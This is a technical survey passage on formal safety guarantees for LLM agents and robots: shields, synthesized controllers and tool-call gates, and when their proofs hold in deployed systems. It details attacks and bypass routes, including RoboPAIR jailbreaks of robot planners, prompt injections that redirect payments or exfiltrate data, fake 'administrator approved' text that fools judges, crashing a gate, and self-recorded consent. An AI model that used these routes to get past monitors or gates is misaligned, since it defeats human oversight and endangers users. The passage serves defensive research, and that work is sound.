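The new shield was also compared with AgentSpec, which was given automatically generated rules and blocks tool calls without suggesting what to do next. On one set of tasks, the open-weights language model Gemma 4 succeeded 51% of the time without a guardrail, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with the new shield. The shield's suggestions may explain why it did better than AgentSpec, but each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the difference could also be due to chance.

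The shield also depends on a language model at run time to turn free-text tool results into labels that the game can use. If that language model mislabels a 450 km trip as longer than 500 km, the shield will allow a flight that the manual forbids.

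## Synthesized controllers for robots and dialogue agents

Unlike a scaffold for tool calls, a controller for a walking robot or a dialogue agent often can't just refuse a proposal and wait for a better one. Three systems deal with this in different ways:

- SafeTap, by Rodríguez and Sánchez, replaces an unsafe movement with a safe one.
- RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out.
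- The storytelling agent that Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito (2025) describe in *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents* uses a synthesized automaton to tell the language model what to write next.

| | SafeTap | RoboGuard | Storytelling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | the robot's surroundings | none | the user and the language model |
| What the method computes | a shield | a check of each plan, with a fallback | an automaton that picks instructions |
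| Who writes the formulas | people | a language model | people |
| Does the guarantee cover every output of the language model that acts? | yes | yes, relative to the written formulas | no |

### A shield for a walking robot

SafeTap controls a simulated four-legged robot. A person or a planning language model writes a command such as "Trot slowly and turn left", and a second language model translates it into a 17-bit word. Eight bits describe which feet touch the ground now and next, two select the gait, and four set the speed from 0 to 15. The last three control turning, crouching and jumping. Ordinary code makes sure the result is a valid word, even if the command makes no sense.

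A 20-bit word describes the surroundings: terrain, slope, nearby obstacles, wind, battery level and whether something has just disturbed the robot. The two words together have $2^{37}$ possible values, about 137 billion. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore write requirements as comparisons between whole fields, using LTL modulo theories, rather than as formulas about 37 separate bits. One of their examples is

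$$G(\mathit{terrain} = \mathit{slippery} \rightarrow \mathit{speed} \le 3).$$

Suppose the robot is trotting quickly when the ground changes. One turn then goes as follows:

1. The sensors report slippery terrain.
2. The planner asks for more speed, and the translator produces an action whose speed bits are 1100, which is 12.
3. The shield compares 12 with the limit of 3 and rejects the action.
4. A correction function computes a replacement, for example the same movement with speed bits 0011, which is 3.
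5. The robot executes the replacement, and the shield updates its own state to match.

On flat ground, the same action would have passed unchanged.

The correction function is what logicians call a Skolem function. If $R(e,a)$ means that action $a$ is acceptable in surroundings $e$, synthesis first establishes that every $e$ has some acceptable $a$. It then constructs a function $h$ that finds one:

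$$\forall e:\; R(e, h(e)).$$

This condition doesn't require the replacement to resemble the proposal. A function that always sets the speed to 0 would also satisfy the speed rule. Rodríguez and colleagues, in their work on shields for LTL modulo theories, describe how to add an objective so that the shield picks the acceptable value that best meets it.

The adversary in this game chooses only the 20-bit word for the surroundings. It can make the ground slippery from one step to the next, but it must respect any assumptions in the specification, such as a limit on how fast the slope changes. The shield chooses the action. The language model's proposal is an extra input that the shield can follow or override, so the model isn't a player.

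The guarantee nevertheless covers every proposal. The shield has a winning strategy that doesn't need the language model, and it lets a proposal through only if the resulting state is safe.

The safety test can't enforce every requirement, though. Another of Rodríguez and Sánchez's examples requires the robot to eventually switch to a walk after a disturbance. If a language model proposes trotting at every step, the robot never reaches an unsafe state, so every proposal would pass the test and the robot would never walk. The test can enforce the switch only if the requirement sets a deadline.

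Some of the examples hardly need synthesis. The speed rule and the rules against galloping on steep slopes and jumping with a low battery each concern a single step, so a few if-statements could enforce all three. The controller has to look ahead when one action limits the next. For instance, if the robot could slow down by only four levels per step, it would have to stay at speed 7 or below even on flat ground, because the next step might be slippery.

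Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four types of robot, with 120 scenarios for each and 1,000 steps (20 seconds) per scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled all the language model roles. The numbers of safety violations were:

| Source of commands | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 495 | 0 |
| Planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations | 356 | 0 |

In the last row, another language model explained each correction to the planner in ordinary language. In longer runs, these explanations reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, so fewer corrections were needed, but the guarantee stayed the same.

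The zeros show that the shield enforces its own requirements, but not that the robot stays upright. In a separate test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", Rodríguez and Sánchez counted 104 instability events without the shield but give no count with it.

In the same test, the shield lowered the average speed from 10.95 to 7.08. If the reported intervention rate of about 7% is a share of steps, it can't explain such a large drop, because the average would have fallen by only about 1 even if every intervention had cut the speed by the full 15 levels.

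The shield took 0.095 milliseconds of the 20 available per step. Translating a command reportedly took 3.58 milliseconds, which is surprisingly short, since a hosted language model usually takes far longer than 20 milliseconds to answer. A real robot would probably have to keep following an old command while it waited for the next one. The shield could still check the old command against new sensor readings at every step, which is a good reason to keep the shield separate from the language model. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't report how long the synthesis took, and they haven't yet tested SafeTap on a physical robot.

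### Rules written by a trusted language model

People write SafeTap's requirements in advance. This is difficult for a robot that explores an unfamiliar building, because "do not harm anyone" has to become a rule about people and objects that the robot hasn't found yet. RoboGuard instead uses a language model to write such rules as formulas while the robot works.

Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" language model. It never sees the user's prompts, so an attacker can't address it directly. It receives a description of the robot's functions, a map of the regions and objects found so far, and three general rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. It applies each rule to the map and writes constraints on the robot's actions. If region 1 is hazardous, for example, the constraint is

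$$G\,\neg\mathit{goto}(\mathit{region\_1}).$$

All the constraints together form the formula $\varphi_{\mathrm{safe}}$.

A different language model plans the robot's actions and does read the user's prompts. RoboGuard converts $\varphi_{\mathrm{safe}}$ into an automaton and feeds it the proposed plan, one action at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard discards the plan and requires only that the robot satisfy $\varphi_{\mathrm{safe}}$. When the constraints only forbid certain places, the robot can satisfy them by standing still.

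Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies $\varphi_{\mathrm{safe}}$ whatever the language-model planner proposes, even if an attacker fully controls it. The theorem can hold only if the constraints are consistent, since no plan satisfies a contradictory formula.

The RoboGuard paper describes RoboGuard's second stage as control synthesis, but that stage doesn't solve a game. The automaton reads only the robot's own planned actions, and no opponent moves people or objects. RoboGuard instead writes new constraints when the map changes. In one test on a real robot, the planner was instructed to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away. Before a robot enters a narrow corridor, a controller computed from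 a game could account for the possibility that someone might step into it.

The attack experiments covered seven kinds of harm, including planting a bomb, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each request and tried them in three kinds of simulated environment, which gave 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack was RoboPAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until the planner complies. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the rule writer. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

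| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request disguised as a film role | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, seeing RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also seeing the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, seeing the decisions and constraints | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, seeing everything | – | 5.2% |

The planner still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. With only 35 attempts, the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%, and the simulated scenes were harder.

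The theorem covers every plan, but only with respect to the constraints that the language model wrote. The experiments measured harm as people understand it, so the 5.2% attack success rate is consistent with the theorem. Ravichandran and colleagues trace the failures to missing or unsuitable constraints. Some trials, for example, required constraints that treated a hammer as a possible weapon.

The robot's safety therefore depends on the quality of the rule writer. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped it from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in the simulated office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also made its outputs more random, the rate reached 25.7%, although the proof was valid in all three versions.

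Moving the risk from the planner to the rule writer is still an improvement, because the attacker can't talk to the rule writer and a person can read the constraints it writes. But an attacker might tamper with the map instead. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures, and their attacks changed only the prompts.

*NL2RCtrl* (2026) describes a way to limit the risk of a wrong translation. A language model translates a requirement several times, and the method ranks the readings by how often they occur. It then tries to synthesize a controller for a combined specification, and returns nothing if this fails. The probability that it returns a controller that violates the intended requirement is at most a chosen level $\alpha$. The bound is guaranteed only if new requirements are statistically interchangeable with the calibration examples,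 which wouldn't be true of requirements that an attacker selects.

Language models can also propose constraints to make an agent more efficient. In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) have a language model review an agent's past runs and write rules such as "don't craft a second wooden pickaxe". A program then blocks any action that breaks a rule and asks for another. On 100 simulated household tasks, this raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. But if a rule blocks the agent too often, the system deletes it. This is sensible for efficiency rules, but a hijacked language model could remove a safety rule by repeatedly attempting the forbidden action.

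### An automaton that instructs the language model

Rothkopf and colleagues' agent writes interactive adventure stories. One requirement is that the player can't enter a cave before visiting a market. Each turn has three steps:

1. An "evaluator" language model reads the latest passage and answers questions such as "Is the main character in a cave?" with yes or no.
2. The automaton combines these answers with its own state and selects an instruction, such as "write a passage where the reader encounters a market".
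3. A "generator" language model receives the instruction, the user's message and a summary of the story, and writes the next passage.

The specification is in Temporal Stream Logic, a relative of LTL whose formulas can refer to tests and functions without describing what they compute. Here the test "in a cave" and the function "write a cave scene" are both calls to a language model. A synthesized strategy must satisfy the formula however these tests and functions behave, so the guarantee seems to cover every language model.

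But the formula has the form *assumption → guarantee*, and the assumption is that the language model obeys. With *ask* for "the automaton requests a cave scene", the relevant parts are

$$G(\mathit{ask} \leftrightarrow X\,\mathit{cave}) \;\rightarrow\; (\neg\mathit{cave}\;W\;\mathit{market}).$$

If the generator writes a cave scene that nobody requested, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies, so the player can be in the cave too early. Without the assumption, the requirement would be unrealizable, because the generator could start the story in a cave.

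The published excerpt of the synthesized code shows the effect of this assumption. After requesting a cave scene, the automaton enters a state whose branches all require that the player is in a cave. If the generator did not produce a cave scene, no branch applies and the code selects no next instruction. The code still meets its specification, which rules this case out.

Rothkopf and colleagues call the correct choice of instructions "procedural adherence", and the automaton achieves it 100% of the time by construction. Whether the text follows the instruction is a separate property, which they call "point-in-time adherence" and don't guarantee. Their experiments with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, measured the two together. They played 75 games of 20 passages for each task and counted a game as failed if any passage broke a rule:

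| Rules | With automaton | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cave only after a town and a market | 96.00% | 86.60% |
| The same, starting in a forest | 96.00% | 89.33% |
| Cave rule, plus counting safe choices | 98.67% | 14.67% |
| All of these | 97.33% | 16.00% |

Much of the difference arose because GPT-4 often miscounted in the last two tasks, where the story had to take a certain turn after the player had made three safe choices. A counter in ordinary code would have prevented these errors without synthesis. Current language models would almost certainly count the choices correctly, so the gap would probably be much smaller today. Another advantage of synthesis over a long prompt is that it reports when two rules conflict.

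An instruction can't give the same guarantee as a shield because of the order of moves. In SafeTap, the language model proposes an action and the shield moves last, so an unsafe action never reaches the robot's legs. In the storytelling agent, the automaton moves first and the language model moves last, and the model's text goes straight to the user. A better instruction makes a bad passage less likely but can't rule it out.

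The evaluator introduces a second source of error. In the formula, *market* means only that a language model answered yes when asked whether the player had visited a market. If a character merely talks about a market and the evaluator answers yes, the automaton correctly requests a cave scene, and the story breaks the rule even though the generator follows every instruction. The user's messages also influence the passages the evaluator reads, so a user could try to provoke a wrong answer. If the game's code tracked the player's location, the automaton wouldn't need an evaluator for it.

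Rothkopf and colleagues mention a possible extension in which a monitor checks each passage and has the language model rewrite any that break a rule. Such an agent would block outputs as well as give instructions. If another language model did the checking, its mistakes would still let bad passages through. The generator might also fail on every attempt, so the scaffold would need a fallback passage written in advance by a person.

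## Judging whether the guarantee holds in the running system

A controller can win its game and still fail in production, because the proof covers only a graph, not the real servers where harm happens. Anyone testing the claim "safe whatever the language model outputs" can set the language model aside, but needs to check that the graph matches the running system, that a scaffold can enforce the requirement at all, and that the agent still gets useful work done.

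### Four conditions for carrying the proof over

Gu and Zhu connect the graph to the system with a relation $\mathcal{R}$. The pair $(x, M)$ belongs to $\mathcal{R}$ if the scaffold's recorded state $M$ correctly describes the real state $x$, which includes every file, credential and message. They prove that the running system never enters an unsafe state if the controller is safe on the graph and four conditions hold:

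| Condition | What must be true | A failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Matching start | The first recorded state describes the real system. | The record begins with an approval that no human gave. |
| Faithful steps | The record still describes the real state after every step. | The scaffold records the deletion of a production database as the deletion of a staging copy. |
| Bad states recognized | The real state is safe whenever the recorded state isn't marked as bad. | A credential has leaked, but nobody marked the corresponding states as bad. |
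| Complete mediation | No consequential action skips the check, and the scaffold records every outside event. | The agent deploys from a shell, or an incident freezes releases and the scaffold never hears of it. |

The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. The record matches the system at the start, and complete mediation ensures that every later step is an allowed action, a recorded event or an internal step such as reasoning. Faithful steps preserve the match, and the controller keeps the record out of bad states, so the real state is safe too. Each failure in the table can occur in a system that meets the other three conditions, so the proof needs all four.

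The person who writes the graph determines whether its start state matches the running system's and whether its set of bad states is complete. Developers can enforce part of complete mediation with a sandbox and a trusted broker that holds all the credentials, so that shell commands have none to log in with. A simple test is to open a shell in the agent's sandbox and try to deploy without the scaffold. If the deployment succeeds, the proof does not apply to the running system.

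Outside events are harder to handle because a sandbox can't make a monitoring system report an incident. Gu and Zhu distinguish these events by source. A tool's response comes back to the scaffold because the scaffold made the call. Developers can arrange for a human approval to count only when the reviewer enters it through the scaffold's own authenticated interface. For incidents and completed rollouts, the scaffold depends on a report from whichever system observes them. The scaffold halts when an event matches no move in the graph, but this doesn't help if a report never arrives. It also doesn't catch late reports, because an incident reported late still matches a move.

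### An incident between the check and the action

The controller for the two-phase release allows *switch* when a release is staged and refuses it during a freeze. It can still lose in the following way:

1. The language model proposes *switch* while the release is in state S.
2. The scaffold sees no freeze and allows the call.
3. An incident freezes releases.
4. The infrastructure moves users to the new version.

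The controller's choice was correct for the state it read, but the release went live during a freeze. The game graph doesn't contain this run because it treats *switch* as a single move, so an incident can only come before or after it.

This is why Gu and Zhu require an allowed action to take effect together with its record. The scaffold must also process decisions and events one at a time, even if several agents make proposals at once. It must record events only after they happen. If it recorded the end of a freeze too early, for example, it could allow a release while the freeze was still in force.

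Gu and Zhu suggest the scaffold can query the source of a freeze for its current status before allowing a release. This narrows the gap, but a freeze can still begin just after the query returns. Closing the gap requires support from the service that carries out the action. If the deployment service stores the freeze flag itself, it can check the flag and switch users in one transaction.

If the service can't do this, the modeller should include the gap in the game by splitting *switch* into a request, which the scaffold can refuse, and a completion, which it can't. An incident can then occur between them, just as it could during the one-phase rollout. The removal algorithm removes the states after the request, so the controller has to refuse every *switch*. The safety of the two-phase release therefore depends on whether *switch* is atomic, meaning nothing can happen partway through it.

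### Harmful arguments in permitted calls

Even when all four conditions hold, Gu and Zhu's guarantee covers only which actions happen, in what order and how often. As they acknowledge, an injected request that passes every check will run, whatever its purpose. A refusal can also leak information, because an injected instruction can have the agent attempt a protected action, learn something from the refusal and send it out through a later call that the scaffold permits.

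Some requirements are about content, such as "never email personal data to an outside address". Ordinary code in the scaffold can check the address, but judging the text usually requires a classifier or another language model. Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that use tools. When calibrated to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge blocked everything. With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. Judges might do better with real tool calls, which provide more context than a bare instruction.

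An attacker can also influence a judge. When Ray added to the text a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. The added text would not affect a scaffold that looks up the approval in its own records. Any part of a safety claim that depends on a judge is a measurement, and it can change when the attacker changes the text.

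### Testing whether the recorded state is enough

Steps can't be faithful if the record leaves out a fact that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei look for such omissions in logs. Their risk certificates assume that what happens next depends only on the current abstract state and action. To test this, they take each state–action pair with enough data and group its results by the preceding state. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether the groups differ by more than chance. Among the pairs that fail the test, they limit the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

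None of the 160 testable pairs on the grid failed, nor did any of the 15 in the file-system sandbox. Deleting the fact "the agent has confirmation" from the sandbox's state made 4 of the 7 testable pairs fail, so the test can detect at least some missing facts.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the test covers only situations that are common in the logs and may miss the influence of something that happened ten steps earlier. Looking further back quickly leaves too little data to test. When Baheri and Wei grouped the results by the previous action as well as the previous state, no pair on the grid had enough observations. They also warn that an engineer who adds a fact after a failed test should use separate logs for the final certificate.

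Even a small dependence on the past can matter. Suppose the next-state probabilities for the same abstract state and action can differ by up to $\eta$, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. Baheri and Wei prove that the risk bound for $T$ calls then rises by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,\eta.$$

The sandbox allows 10 calls and has a risk budget of 5%, so $\eta = 0.01$ could already use up the whole budget. But when the sandbox data were shuffled to remove any real dependence, the largest difference still reached about 0.2 in one shuffle out of 20, so a dependence big enough to invalidate the certificate could easily go unnoticed.

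Developers can test a game graph without probabilities more simply, by replaying their logs through it and looking for results that it has no move for. One such result proves the graph wrong, but finding none proves little about situations that the logs don't contain.

### Which requirements a gate can enforce

A gate is the part of a scaffold that sees each proposed action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. Ray's definition of enforcement has two parts:

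- The gate is sound if the actions that take effect never violate the requirement, whatever the agent proposes.
- The gate is transparent if it changes nothing when the proposals already meet the requirement.

Without transparency, a gate that blocks everything would count as enforcing any safety requirement. Ray's theorem says that for a nonempty requirement $P$ (one that at least one run meets),

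$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety requirement and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

$\mathrm{Good}(P)$ is the set of finite action sequences that haven't violated $P$. $\mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ contains the sets of sequences that a deterministic automaton with registers and counters can recognize. $\mathcal{T}$ specifies which comparisons the automaton can make, and $\Pi$ is a fixed list of yes-or-no questions answered from outside the automaton, such as "does this text contain personal data?" If the gate may run any program, the second condition requires only that some program can decide, given those answers, whether a finite sequence is in $\mathrm{Good}(P)$.

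If $P$ is a safety requirement, the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton and blocks any action that would take it to a bad state. If $P$ isn't a safety requirement, some infinite run violates $P$ even though every finite prefix of that run could still be extended to satisfy $P$. The gate has to allow each action in this run because the proposals may still turn out to meet the requirement, so it allows the entire violating run.

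Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A gate has to let the payment through, since the confirmation may follow, and it can't take the payment back if none does. An edit automaton, an older theoretical model of an enforcer, can hold actions back and release them later. It can enforce this requirement by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then running both. Gates can therefore enforce strictly fewer requirements than edit automata, even if they can replace actions. An agent's scaffold often can't hold calls back this way, because the language model needs the result of one call before it can write the next.

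The theorem assumes that the answers in $\Pi$ are correct, so it doesn't account for judges' errors. It also assumes that a blocked action has no effect, which leaves out retries and any information the language model gets from the refusal.

The theorem covers only events proposed to the gate, so it doesn't help with *completion* in the release agent. Checking one call at a time is enough if the scaffold can refuse every event that could complete a violation, but otherwise the designer has to solve the game.

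Ray also asks whether a program can tell in advance if a set of rules will ever block anything, which would help find useless rules. No algorithm can decide this in general when the rules use two counters that can go up or down and be tested for zero. It is decidable for a restricted class in which counters only go up, which is enough for a spending limit per recipient.

### Three systems that enforce given rules

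Three systems show what the claimed guarantee means when nobody has solved a game. Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) enforces rules about the order of tool calls. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a written policy into a gate. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) limits what an agent may do while it tests websites for vulnerabilities.

| | Agent-C | NOMOS | Alignment contracts |
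|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | every session that ends normally meets the rules | none about safety | the effects that the monitor allows satisfy the contract |
| Language model outputs covered | all | all tool calls, though without a theorem | all |
| What users must trust | the rules, the solver and the functions that read the tools' state | the compiled rules and the conditions they use | the contract, the monitor and the description of each effect |
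| Looks ahead to events it can't block? | no | no | no |

Agent-C translates its rules and the calls made so far into logical formulas. When the language model proposes a call, a solver checks whether some continuation of the session would still meet the rules. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another. With open-weights language models, it can check and correct the call while the model is still writing it, keeping the acceptable part.

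This is a satisfiability check because it tests only whether a good continuation exists. Suppose a confirmation must follow every refund. Agent-C allows the refund because a confirmation could follow. If the language model then tries to end the session without one, Agent-C ends it in an error state, although the customer has already received the money. The theorem excludes sessions that end in an error state.

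Agent-C can look up the tools' current state, so it could enforce the developers' original rule, "start only if releases aren't frozen", but that rule fails when an incident comes after *start*. A rule that forbids *switch* during a freeze would work in the two-phase version. An enforcer of this kind can run the controller that synthesis finds, but it can't determine that the rollout needs a second phase. Agent-C also depends on atomicity, because Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' state.

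For actions that need the user's consent, the agent has an extra tool called `action_confirmed`, which records that the user has approved. If the language model can call this tool freely, as the description suggests, it can record an approval that the user never gave. A check of the record would then find no violation, even though the agent acted without consent.

In all reported tests, Agent-C followed its rules 100% of the time, as the theorem predicts. Without a guardrail, three Qwen3 language models followed the rules between 23% and 38% of the time on ordinary customer-service tasks. These figures measure compliance with the formal rules, not whether those rules capture the written policy.

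In NOMOS, a language model proposes rules from a policy document, and a program then removes or repairs rules that can't work. For example, "authenticate the user first" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the tools that do the authentication. Structural defects like this affected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13% of the 53 for a shop. The program checks for most of these defects one rule at a time, so two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Gu and Zhu's nonblocking computation would detect this deadlock, because no finished state would be reachable.

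At run time, the NOMOS gate uses no language model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't create an approval by claiming to have one. The share of state-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The gate applies its rules mechanically, so the remaining violations presumably come from rules that are missing or too weak. In 288 attacked banking tasks, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of them the agent sent the injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allows.

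A contract in David and colleagues' system lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden effects, the budgets, and where findings may be sent. In their example, an agent may send up to 10,000 GET or HEAD requests to subdomains of one website. When a page on that site contains a hidden instruction to send all findings to an attacker's address, the monitor blocks the resulting request because the address isn't a permitted target.

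The proof is short, since every effect that the monitor allows has passed the check, and Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked it. The proof assumes that every effect reaches the monitor before it happens and with a correct description, which is harder to ensure. For encrypted web traffic, a monitor in the operating system's kernel can see the destination but can't tell GET from POST, so the monitor has to inspect requests before encryption. The description also omits the page's path. If a website deletes a record in response to a GET request, the monitor can't distinguish that request from reading a page.

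The core contract has no clause for time, so it can't stop the agent when the agreed testing period ends. David and colleagues report no measurements of how well the approach works in practice.

### When the gate lacks a fact or stops working

Yu and colleagues distinguish preconditions, which block a call until a condition is true, from prohibitions, which block a call while a condition is true. When the relevant fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through. For example, the prohibition "refuse *switch* while releases are frozen" fails if the report of the freeze gets lost. Developers can turn it into the precondition "allow *switch* only if the deployment service confirms that there is no freeze".

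When the gate itself fails, the system must either refuse calls or let them through. Agent-C runs a call only if its solver finds a good continuation, so it should refuse the call if the solver reaches its two-minute time limit. A gate that lets calls through when it crashes violates complete mediation, and an attacker can bypass it by finding an input that crashes it. Testers can stop the gate's process during a session and see whether the agent's tools still work.

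### What blocking costs

Refusing calls can leave an agent safe but nearly useless. Dantas and colleagues' survey discusses this problem as the "verifier tax". In the study the term comes from, enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly.

Ray's experiments on AgentDojo show a similar drawback on a smaller scale. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but its effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant.

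With NOMOS, success on banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% when there was no attack. Some legitimate tasks require a payment to an account number that appears only in a file, such as a bill. The account number in an injected instruction also comes from something the agent reads, so the gate blocks both payments. In a test with workplace chat tools, repairing one rule that had never taken effect reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

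In other tests, blocking left task success unchanged or raised it. Baheri and Wei's shield raised the success rate of one small language model and left that of a larger one unchanged. Agent-C raised success on retail tasks from 25.5% to 53.3% for Qwen3-32B. It raised overall success from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of the gain may come from runs that would have finished the task without Agent-C but would have violated the policy.

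The experiments use different tasks and language models, so they can't isolate what makes blocking interfere with task completion. Blocking plausibly interferes little when the rules rarely refuse legitimate calls and the language model can find a permitted alternative after a refusal.

Developers can find some excessive blocking before deployment. Yu and colleagues replay their rules over recordings of the agent working without a gate and count how many calls the rules would have refused in successful runs. On a set of telecom tasks, one rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests because it reversed the policy's meaning.

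Recordings made without a gate can't show how the agent would react to a refusal. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically without a gate but differently once it blocks a call, with one stopping safely and the other proposing a new violation. The experiments also showed this effect. In 389 tasks that Ray ran both with and without a gate, 5 attacks succeeded only with the first gate and 22 only with the second. Measuring the gate's effect therefore requires rerunning the tasks with the gate switched on.
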